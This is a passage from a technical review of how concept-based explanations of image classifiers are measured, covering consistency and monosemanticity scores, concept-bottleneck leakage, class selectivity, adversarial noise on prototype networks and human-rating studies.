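FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those of CRAFT, which learns separate concepts for each class, and CRP, which treats a network's channels as concepts. The comparison with the original channels is more controlled because both sets of concepts come from the same kind of network, whose activations can be traced exactly to pixels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran CRAFT on a standard ResNet-50 and enlarged its coarse maps to the size of the image. The resulting blurry maps include more background, which could lower CRAFT's score even if its concepts are good.

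They then randomly sampled concepts from different parts of the score range. The consistent ones included a concept for helmets and one for animal muzzles. Both activate for several classes, so they would count against a model on inter-class agreement.

### Label copies in a shared list

Each CRAFT concept belongs to one class, so the within-class baseline of about 0.40 is appropriate. FaCT's concepts come from a list shared across classes, and the baseline is 0.0005 even for a concept that in practice fires for only one class.

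Suppose a concept in such a shared list fires for every flamingo photograph but marks random pixels. Its consistency would be about 0.40, and subtracting 0.0005 would hardly change that. A list of 1,000 such concepts, one per class, would score about as high as FaCT's real concepts, although each would only indicate the class label. If such a concept fired equally for k unrelated classes, only one in k pairs of images would come from the same class, and its score would fall to about 0.40/k.

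Many of FaCT's concepts fire for a wide range of classes, as measured by concept-label entropy, so they are not all label copies. But the rise from 0.09 to 0.37 may partly reflect greater class selectivity, if the sparse concepts fire for fewer classes than the original channels. Researchers could measure this by keeping each concept's images and strengths and randomising only its maps. The flamingo concept would then score about 0, because its own maps are no better than random ones.

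### How the reference model and the choice of images affect the score

The score also depends on the software around DINOv2, so scores from different set-ups are not directly comparable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took the feature vector of a single point on a broom and compared it with every point in other images. With LoftUp's features, even unrelated images were noticeably similar to the broom until centring removed the similarity. Centring made less difference with AnyUp, a newer network for enlarging features.

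DINOv2's features may also group things differently from people. If they are nearly the same for striped and plain crowns, a concept that mixes the two will score well. A concept for the colour red will score badly if the features differ greatly between a red car and a red shirt, even though a person could name that concept at once. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not settle how well DINOv2 suits different kinds of concept or whether another model would be better.

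The score uses only the 5% of active images with the highest activations, with a minimum of ten. For a concept active in 4,000 images, it covers 200, and what the concept marks in the other 3,800 does not affect the score.

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used the C²-score to evaluate a sparse autoencoder for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its concepts scored 0.465 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.30 for two earlier methods. But CFM first smooths CLIP's features according to patterns from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, so part of its lead may come from using closely related models to build and grade the concepts.

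They also varied the number of concepts, and the effect depended on the test. As the number grew from about 4,000 to 16,000, the C²-score fell from 0.488 to 0.418, while scores on tests against human annotations hardly changed or improved slightly. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset with labelled backgrounds such as grass and sky, the annotation-based consistency measure rose from 12.5 to 13.6.

### Monosemanticity scores

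Researchers who study sparse autoencoders often use a simpler measure, the MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, a property close to purity. The score also averages cosine similarities from a separate vision model, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly, but it compares whole images, without an attribution map.

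(The published formula divides by the number of image pairs. A neuron fully active in 50 of 50,000 images could then never score above one millionth. The best published scores are 1.00, so the calculation presumably divides by the sum of the weights.)

Comparing whole images lowers the scores of neurons that respond to small concepts shared by otherwise different images. A neuron that fires for close-up photographs of koalas scores 0.9. A helmet neuron could score much lower, even if it responds to the helmet every time, because photographs of cyclists and football players differ in most other respects. The score also has no random baseline, and its value depends heavily on the reference model. The table gives averages for neurons in the last layer of CLIP and for a sparse autoencoder with four times as many units.

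| Reference model | Original neurons | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.23 |
| CLIP (a smaller version) | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The sparse autoencoder scores 17 times as high as the original neurons with one reference model and 1.3 times as high with the other. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trace such differences to the average cosine similarity between pairs of images. This average was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, and monosemanticity scores followed the same order whichever model was being explained.

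The choice of reference model seems to matter less for ranking neurons. Pach and colleagues showed people the top images for two neurons and asked which set was more focused on one thing. For pairs whose DINOv2 scores differed by 0.3 to 0.4, the majority answer matched the DINOv2 ranking 81% of the time and the CLIP ranking 82% of the time.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a neuron with the same activation on every image scores exactly the average similarity of the sample. This probably explains why the original CLIP neurons all score almost the same (standard deviation 0.0002). Their activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which can leave most images near the middle. If a neuron has a value of 1 for 50 koala photographs and 0.5 for the other 49,950 images, pairs of koalas carry about four millionths of the total weight. The score therefore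 stays at the average, even though the neuron's top 50 images all show koalas. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem by setting most activations to zero, whether or not its concepts are better.

The same paper tested how much sparsity alone contributes to the score, using models that describe places on Earth from satellite data. Sparse autoencoders whose concept dictionaries were left random reached much of the score of trained ones. The trained ones scored higher on average in every case, by a small margin for one model and a larger margin for the other. The paper recommends reporting the average similarity and the random-dictionary result alongside the score.

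*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds class purity, the share of a neuron's active images that come from its most common class. A neuron that copies a label scores 1, while a helmet neuron that fires equally for ten classes scores 0.1. The paper also computes similarities with the same model that the autoencoder explains. Pach and colleagues mainly used a different model, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes. Using the same model can hide mistakes, because a neuron that mixes up phones and rulers will look consistent if the model has similar features for both.

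Filus and Pokuciński don't use a reference model. They take all images in which a concept is active and use Jaccard similarity to measure how much the images' sets of active concepts overlap. They expect a "bird wings" concept, for example, to occur regularly with beaks and feathers. One neuron that fired for animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05, while its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3. But like class agreement, the method gives label copies a perfect score. A helmet concept would score lower because the other active concepts differ between cyclists and football players.

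Very different concepts can also have the same average similarity. If a neuron fires equally for suns and dogs, its example images might have a cosine similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them, which averages 0.5 over many images. A neuron for animals in general might have a cosine similarity of 0.5 for every pair of images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses this by dividing a neuron's example images into two clusters and measuring how much the clusters' overall directions differ.

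*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared a similarity score with the judgments of three vision-language models. Both tests used the top images of units from one DINOv2 layer and from eleven decompositions of it. The paper's own method ranked first by similarity and second by the models' judgments. But one type of sparse autoencoder dropped from third by similarity to seventh by the models' judgments, while principal component analysis rose from tenth to fifth.

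## Controlled experiments on concepts, labels and image location

A network can have high class agreement simply because its training objective rewards it. ProtoPNet's objective partly rewards class agreement, and a later network, BotCL, trains on almost exactly the quantity that the agreement scores measure. On artificial images, where researchers know the right concepts, BotCL classified almost perfectly, but its concepts often covered more than one shape.

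### Training for agreement

The two training terms that attract image regions to ProtoPNet's prototypes or repel them both use the squared distance between a prototype and a cell of the feature map. Training makes both terms as small as possible:

- The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any cell of an image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images.
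- The separation cost is minus the smallest squared distance between any cell and any prototype of another class, again averaged over the training images.

The sparrow photograph from Chen and colleagues has a squared distance of about 0.02 to the clay-coloured sparrow's head prototype and about 0.31 to the Brewer's sparrow prototype. If these are the closest prototypes of each kind, the photograph contributes 0.02 to the first average and −0.31 to the second.

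The cluster cost is low when one cell is close to any of the species' ten prototypes. Two photographs of a species can meet this condition with different prototypes, so the term only loosely encourages agreement within classes. The separation cost lowers agreement between classes more directly, as Chen and colleagues intend. Both this term and the weight of −0.5 penalize the network for a prototype of a shared trait.

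Neither loss term requires the matching cell to show a bird. Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes ended up on the background. Schlinge and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues proposed a pruning step to remove them. ProtoPool later kept both loss terms, although its classes share prototypes.

BotCL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, learns concepts without concept labels. Each concept has an attention map, which shows where in the image the concept matched, and an activation t between 0 and 1. A single linear layer predicts the class from the activations.

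BotCL's contrastive loss compares the concept vectors of pairs of images. It rescales each activation to 2t − 1, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and calculates the dot product s of the two rescaled vectors. With σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the cost of a pair, apart from a weight that corrects for class imbalance, is

−log σ(s) for two images of the same class, and

−log(1 − σ(s)) for two images of different classes.

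For the two clay-coloured sparrows in the opening example, s is 2.56 and the loss is 0.07. For the first clay-coloured sparrow and the Brewer's sparrow, s is −2.28 and the loss is 0.10. If the Brewer's sparrow had the same activations as the first clay-coloured sparrow, the loss for that pair would be 2.71.

Good agreement scores on new photographs would therefore show that BotCL's training had worked and generalized, but not that its concepts make sense, because the loss contains no information about what a concept should look like.

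### Shapes as known concepts

Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 images with 15 kinds of shape and used 2,000 of them for testing. Five shapes determine the class, and each of the 15 classes is a combination of them. The other ten shapes are distractors. An image can belong to several classes at once.

A concept covers a shape in an image if the region it marks overlaps the shape. Wang and colleagues paired each of the five shapes with a concept to maximize total coverage. Completeness measures how well a concept covers its shape across the images, and purity measures whether it covers only that shape. Distinctiveness measures how much the concepts differ in what they cover.

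They compared BotCL with two methods that find concepts in a network's features without class labels. One is k-means, which groups similar features, and the other is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features vary most.

| Method | Concepts | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
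| k-means | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.652 |
| PCA | 5 | 0.458 | 0.170 | 0.298 | 0.571 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |
| k-means | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| PCA | 15 | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.645 |

With 15 concepts, BotCL's accuracy was 0.998. Its classifier is a single linear layer that receives only the concept activations, so the concept vectors must separate the classes almost perfectly. K-means had an accuracy of only 0.747, but its concepts were much purer (0.978, compared with 0.744 for BotCL). Choosing between the two methods by how well their concepts separate the classes would therefore favor the one with less pure concepts.

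Wang and colleagues conclude that more concepts generally improve every measure. This is true of BotCL and k-means, but PCA got slightly worse on every measure except accuracy.

Class agreement does not guarantee that concepts are pure. For example, suppose images of three classes contain a circle, a square or a star. One network has a concept for each shape, and another has three concepts that each match two shapes.

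| Image contains | Circle | Square | Star | Circle or square | Square or star | Circle or star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both networks, images of the same class have identical concept vectors. The rescaled dot product s is 3 within classes and −1 between them, so the contrastive loss is the same. Cosine agreement between classes differs, at 0 for the pure concepts and 0.5 for the mixed ones. But it would not detect mixed concepts if every image of a class contained both a circle and a square, because a concept could then mark the circle in some images and the square in others, with an activation of 1 each time. This can happen with BotCL's artificial classes, which are combinations of shapes.

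Mixed concepts also occur in networks trained on photographs. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows PIP-Net prototypes whose example patches share no single recognisable meaning, and proposes YoursProtoP, a method that splits such prototypes into separate concepts.

A newer measure, also called purity, might not detect them. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, finds the two learned concepts that best match each true concept and bases the score on the gap between them. A learned concept that fires for both suns and dogs could still score well if it is the best match for each and no other learned concept comes close.

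### Changing BotCL's concept terms

BotCL also uses two training losses for its concepts. The individual-consistency loss rewards each concept for marking regions with similar features in different images. The distinctiveness loss penalises different concepts for having similar average features.

The first of these resembles the C²-score, but it takes features from the network being trained rather than from DINOv2. BotCL could therefore reduce the loss by giving circles and squares similar features, without learning to mark only one of the two shapes.

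When Wang and colleagues varied the weights of these two terms on the artificial images, the concept measures changed while accuracy stayed fairly steady. On bird photographs and ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed either, apart from a slight drop on the birds when the weights were zero. Very large weights made training fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that different sets of concepts can classify about equally well. The comparison of two OPAL versions, whose part consistency differed by ten points at nearly equal accuracy, points the same way. (For photographs, nobody has a list of the right concepts, so Wang and colleagues relied on a user study to judge them.)

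The contrastive loss, however, improved accuracy in almost all settings, although it uses the same class labels as the ordinary classification objective. On the birds, BotCL reached 74.0% with it, compared with 69.3% when an image-reconstruction term replaced it and 73.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Training for class agreement can therefore be useful, but the benefit shown here is in classification.

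A final term pushes the activations towards 0 or 1. When Wang and colleagues strengthened this term, accuracy and the concept measures got worse. They explain that an activation also encodes details not covered by the concept's name, such as the size of the area the concept occupies, and that these details are lost when the activation is forced close to 0 or 1.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

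In a concept bottleneck model, the additional information can be about the class itself. Researchers call this leakage. How easily it happens depends on how the two parts of the model learn. Koh and colleagues tried three ways:

- In independent training, the class predictor learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the class predictor then learns from its output.
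- In joint training, both parts learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors.

Joint training improves class predictions by any means available, including by storing class information in the concept activations.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this with knee X-rays. The models predict the severity of arthritis from ten concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the severity grade.

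| Source of the concept value | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

When severity was predicted from only one concept, the activation from joint training always gave a lower error than the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.44 with joint training and 0.80 with the true value. An activation that encoded only the concept could hardly do so much better than the true value, so the jointly trained activation must also have encoded the severity. One activation was nearly as useful as all ten together. Sequential training also gave a lower error than the true value for most concepts, probably because a graded prediction can carry more information than a coarse label, but the improvement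 was usually much smaller.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show the same process in a simpler setting. Their models learn two yes-or-no concepts, and the label is "yes" if at least one of them is present. When joint training gives concept errors full weight (λ = 1), the first concept's activations already depend partly on the label and the other concept. With very little weight on concept errors (λ = 0.01), the activations follow the label more closely than the concept itself.

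This kind of leakage raises agreement within a class. Suppose the three combinations that give a "yes" are equally common. With correct activations, their concept vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and intra-class agreement over many images is about 0.65. If absent concepts in "yes" images instead get an activation of 0.4, the vectors become (1, 0.4), (0.4, 1) and (1, 1), and agreement rises to about 0.90. The model still gets every concept right at the usual threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy doesn't show that the higher agreement comes from leakage.

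### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *CBM-Bench* gives the version for leakage from the label as

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label)),

where I is mutual information and H is the uncertainty about the label. The score for a model is the average over its concepts. In the example with two concepts, suppose each is present in half of all images, independently of the other. The true value of one concept then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. An activation that simply copied the label would remove all of it, so its leakage would be 0.62. A second score measures in the same way how much the predicted concepts reveal about one another beyond what their true values reveal.

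Parisini and colleagues found that these scores strongly predict how models perform when a person corrects their concepts. They also traced leakage to several causes, including weak concept supervision and an incomplete list of concepts. For example, if a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe only a local tissue sample, it may encode signs of metastases, which affect the recommendation, in those concepts. A doctor who corrected the tumour grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

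A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores from a single training run for four kinds of concept model. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two models with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to contain label information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as another form of leakage. PCMNet also has a bypass, in its features from outside the object parts.

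The score also misses label copying when researchers use species-level concept labels, as they usually do for the birds. A model that copies these labels reproduces the true values exactly, so its leakage is 0. Independent training does not prevent the copying either. Detecting it requires labels for individual photographs, such as the original marks that Saralajew and colleagues used.

Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this kind of shortcut in the bird photographs, using several methods that estimate which pixels affect a concept. In the examples they show, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg, after both joint and independent training. Any part of the bird that identifies the species is enough to predict a species-level label. But the researchers caution that these pixel methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

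*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tests location in the other direction, starting from a point that people annotated as, say, a wing. It finds the ten concepts that best match the image there and checks whether any of their names mentions a wing. At least one name mentioned the annotated part for 66% of points on the birds and 84% on the cars. The test is lenient because it allows ten attempts. If a fifth of all concept names mentioned wings, ten random concepts would include at least one of them 89% of the time. The test can also be too strict, since "solid orange feather" may describe a wing correctly without naming it.

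Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce leakage. The simplest is to pass only "present" or "absent" to the class predictor, which would undo the increase from 0.65 to 0.90 in the example above. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that using yes-or-no concepts instead of graded activations lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on the birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts but takes into account which ones tend to occur together. It reached 72.4% and 40.0%, so avoiding graded activations need not make a model less accurate.

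*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps richer representations but adds a component that predicts each representation from its concept's value alone. Extra information makes a representation harder to predict, so training can discourage including it.

### Networks with less class-selective units

Low agreement between classes is easiest to achieve if each concept fires for a single class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need such units. For each unit, they calculated its average activation on every class and defined its class selectivity as

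selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the average for the class with the highest activation and b is the average for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one scores 1.

They added the network's average selectivity to the training objective, with a weight that could suppress or encourage it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

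| Training | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Selectivity moderately suppressed | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Selectivity strongly suppressed | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others on average, and a unit with a selectivity of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly. Below about 0.10, further reductions in selectivity made the network less accurate. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight Leavitt and Morcos tried, and at a large weight accuracy fell to about 25%.

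Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in networks trained on CIFAR-10, another set of small images, but these networks needed little selectivity to remain accurate. In one network, a twentyfold reduction lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

A network could reduce the penalty without losing selectivity overall by spreading it over combinations of units, much as the rotated sparrow concepts preserved all the information in the original ones. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest achievable selectivity stayed about the same. Part-prototype networks take their prototypes' features from these late layers, so the finding is weakest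 in the layers most relevant to them.

The experiments also measure accuracy, not whether people understand the units, but they do undermine the idea that a good classifier needs each concept to belong to a single class. When units respond more evenly to all classes, concept vectors from different classes will tend to have a higher cosine similarity, so a metric that rewards low inter-class agreement would give the more accurate network a lower score. But the selectivity index is a poor measure of whether a few classes share a concept. In a dataset with 200 classes, a concept that fires equally for ten of them and never for the others has a selectivity of 0.91.

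Some newer models are designed to avoid class-specific concepts. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) built a medical image classifier with an attention mechanism similar to BotCL's. One training term stops each concept from serving only one diagnosis, so that the model can use it to compare several. On all five datasets, the classifier was the most accurate of the compared models that use a fixed, pretrained image network. Many other design choices contributed to this accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the training term helped.

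They also planted a misleading cue that predicted the label during training. The cue ended up in one group of concepts, and removing that group raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the cue pointed to the wrong label. Like the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, such a cue could improve both agreement scores.

### Noise and image compression

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) had already added a cue to ProtoPNet's training data. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training photographs of those species with strong JPEG compression. People barely notice the difference, but the network can use it to determine which group of 100 species a photograph belongs to.

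| Underlying network | Accuracy with the same 100 species compressed | Accuracy with no species compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests. Assuming the two halves were the same size and equally easy at first, accuracy on the species with compressed training photographs fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18%. Their prototypes also matched much less strongly without compression. But the explanations had shown ordinary image patches, with no sign that compression mattered.

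Measuring class agreement on the compressed test photographs would also have missed this, because all test photographs of an affected species contain the same kind of artefact, and prototypes that respond to it would activate consistently. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy was 75% to 78% on both test sets. The similarity scores became less erratic, although some of the problem remained.

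In their other experiment, they added noise to a correctly classified photograph to move a prototype's best match, for example from the bird's head to its stomach. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the published examples, the prototype matched the wrong place with a high similarity score, and the network still classified the species correctly. The prototype's entry in the concept vector can therefore stay high while the explanation points to the wrong part of the bird.

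The attack succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. An attack counted as successful if any one of the five most active prototypes matched another place better than its original one, which is a fairly easy target. Such noise is also unlikely to occur by accident. Training the networks to withstand the attack reduced its success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. The 2023 benchmark of part-prototype networks later included a stability score, which made added noise a regular part of such comparisons.

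### Changing the image outside the highlighted region

Even without noise on the bird, a heat map can misrepresent what caused an activation, because a cell of the feature map may also depend on pixels outside the highlighted region. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measured this by changing only the pixels outside that region.

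For each test photograph, they take the most active prototype and draw a box around the highest 10% of values on its enlarged similarity map. They then alter only pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps that aim to lower the activation as much as possible. If the box really contained everything the prototype responded to, nothing would happen. The benchmark records three changes:

- Activation change is the drop in the prototype's activation, as a percentage of its original value.
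- Location change is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, as a share of their combined area.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that are more active than this one.

| Network | Dataset | Activation change (%) | Location change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
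| ProtoPool | Birds | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 6.5 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| TesNet | Birds | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 28.4 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 88.1 → 78.1 |
| TesNet | Cars | 1.8 | 15.3 | 1.7 | 91.8 → 86.6 |

ProtoPNet's strongest activation fell by about a quarter although the highlighted region had not changed. The activation change is the clearest evidence in the table. Accuracy can fall legitimately, since other prototypes may respond to parts of the bird outside the box. The changes are designed to do as much damage as possible, so the figures describe a worst case rather than the surroundings' effect on a typical prediction.

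The underlying network makes a large difference. When VGG16 replaced ResNet34, ProtoPNet's activation change on the birds was 7.0%. Sacha and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller area that each VGG16 cell depends on. TesNet's advantage seems to come from its similarity function, because TesNet remained about as robust when they removed its special training terms.

They also found a remedy that works for most of these networks. During training, they hide random rectangles of the image. They then pass each image through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's region masked, and penalise any change in the similarity map. With both methods, ProtoPNet's activation change on the birds fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and its location change from 24.0% to 8.5%. Accuracy on the original photographs was almost unchanged at 76.5%. Two ProtoPNets can therefore be equally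 accurate even if one relies far more on pixels outside the region it shows. ProtoPool improved much less, with an activation change of 8.4% and a location change of 30.0%.

In OPAL, a prototype's contribution comes from exactly one cell of the feature map, the one that matches the prototype most strongly. In recent work, Carretero and colleagues call the corresponding image patch "the exact evidence" behind that contribution. But the patch is the exact evidence only if the cell does not depend on the rest of the image.

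## Studies with human judges

Researchers have asked people to name and rate concepts, compare prototypes with the regions they match, and guess a class from an explanation. No published study appears to have also measured agreement within or between classes for the concepts people judged, so the human evidence on class agreement is indirect.

### Naming BotCL's concepts

Wang and colleagues tested whether people see one recurring thing in each of BotCL's concepts. Paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at images with the concept's region highlighted and chose phrases for it from a fixed list, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. Twenty participants judged each handwritten-digit concept, and 30 judged each bird concept. As controls, Wang and colleagues used the same images with regions they had marked by hand and with random scribbles.

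The first column of results is the share of answers other than "None of them". Agreement is the share of pairs of answers that matched exactly. Overlap measures how similarly people described different concepts, so lower is better.

| Images | Highlighted regions | Found something | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Birds | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
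| Birds | Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |
| Digits | Marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| Digits | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| Digits | Random scribbles | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |

On birds, people agreed about BotCL's concepts almost as often as about hand-marked ones. Two people gave the same description of a hand-marked concept only about 60% of the time, so 0.595 is a more realistic ceiling for agreement than 1. BotCL's agreement score on birds was 84% of the way from the score for scribbles to the score for hand-marked regions, but only 62% of the way on digits.

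The agreement scores seem to leave out people who chose "None of them". About 79% of answers for the scribbled birds were "None of them", and counting these as matches would have put agreement above 0.6 instead of at 0.198. The score for scribbles therefore covers only the minority who thought they saw something.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the overlap scores that BotCL's concepts are distinct from one another. The results on digits support this, but on birds, careful annotation and scribbles get nearly the same score, and BotCL's score is closer to that of the scribbles.

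Like the part consistency score, the study tests the consistency of individual concepts, but it uses human judges instead of annotated parts. BotCL's contrastive loss rewards class agreement, so the results show that a network can be trained for class agreement and still have concepts that people can name. The study did not compare versions with and without this loss, so it is unknown whether the loss helped. BotCL also trains each concept to mark similar features in different images, which is at least as likely to explain why people could name the concepts.

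In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) evaluated their own model, LCBM, by asking 72 people 18 questions each. Participants chose the image that best represented a concept, looked for an intruder among images of one concept, or named a set of images. De Santis and colleagues conclude that LCBM's concepts are more intuitive than those of earlier models.

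People can find an intruder easily even when a concept only copies the class label. If a concept copied the label "flamingo", for example, its images would all show flamingos, and anyone could spot a ship among them. The task would rule out label copying only if the intruder came from the same class as the other images.

### Ratings of FaCT's concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed 38 volunteers the ten images that activated a concept most strongly. The volunteers decided whether the images "correspond to a single, human-understandable concept", and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the concept was. Here too, consistency is a property of one concept.

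The study used 100 FaCT concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late layer of a DenseNet-121, along with 30 of the network's original channels from each layer. Each FaCT concept had two versions, one with maps of the pixels that activated it and one without, and nobody saw both versions of a concept. This gave 460 sets of images, divided among ten groups of participants, so about four people rated each set.

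Participants rated FaCT's concepts higher than the original channels in both layers. With the maps, ratings of early-layer concepts were about half a point higher on average, and the rating of one concept, for upward curves, was 2.5 points higher. However, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot the comparison only for concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. With so few raters, some of these concepts will have been rated low by chance and would have scored higher the second time even without maps. The maps may therefore account for only part of the increase.

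Participants' ratings of late-layer concepts correlated with the concepts' C²-scores, which use DINOv2 features to measure whether a concept marks similar things in different images. The rank correlation, calculated separately for each participant, was positive for all 38, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues caution that they designed the study to compare FaCT's concepts with the baselines, not to test the metric. A dedicated study could, for example, ask people to judge rankings of concepts. Each participant saw about 23 late-layer sets, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but 38 positive values are very unlikely to be chance. If the calculation included the original channels, which score lower than FaCT's concepts on both measures, that difference may account for part of the correlation. The C²-score might then be worse at ranking FaCT's concepts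 against each other.

The result fits the experiment by Pach and colleagues, in which people mostly agreed with rankings based on DINOv2 similarity. Both support metrics that compare what a concept responds to in different images, which class agreement does not do. The ratings without maps have the same weakness as the intruder task, because a concept that fired for every flamingo photograph but marked random pixels would look like a good flamingo concept.

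### ProtoTree's good prototypes and poor matches

ProtoTree had the lowest part consistency of any network in the 2023 benchmark by Huang and colleagues. Yet people judged about 90% of its prototypes acceptable in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023).

Davoodi and colleagues tested six part-prototype networks and a method that finds concepts without class labels. They used images of birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. All the networks were based on ResNet-18. Participants on Mechanical Turk had to pass a qualification test, and later batches included check questions with known answers. Participants saw prototypes from two methods side by side and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype had to mark relevant, identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else.

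A second experiment paired each prototype with the region it matched in another image. Participants saw two such pairs and decided which, if any, showed conceptually similar regions. The table gives the results of both experiments for the five networks also in the 2023 benchmark.

| Network | Prototype acceptable (%) | Prototype and match similar (%) | Part consistency in the 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
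| TesNet | 95.18 | 42.98 | 46.8–63.1 |
| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 34.97 | 10.0–21.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 40.41 | 15.1–31.6 |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 31.71 | 32.4–48.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26 | 35.03 | 39.9–61.4 |

The different questions explain most of the contrast for ProtoTree. The first experiment showed each prototype in a single image, so a prototype could pass by marking a bird's head in that image, even if it matched tails and twigs in others. Part consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same part across images. The second experiment is closer to this measure, and people judged only 35% of ProtoTree's matches similar to the prototype.

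Differences in datasets and underlying networks are less convincing explanations. Huang and colleagues found that ProtoTree's part consistency was low with all five underlying networks they tried, and Davoodi and colleagues observed that ProtoTree's prototypes looked good on all three datasets.

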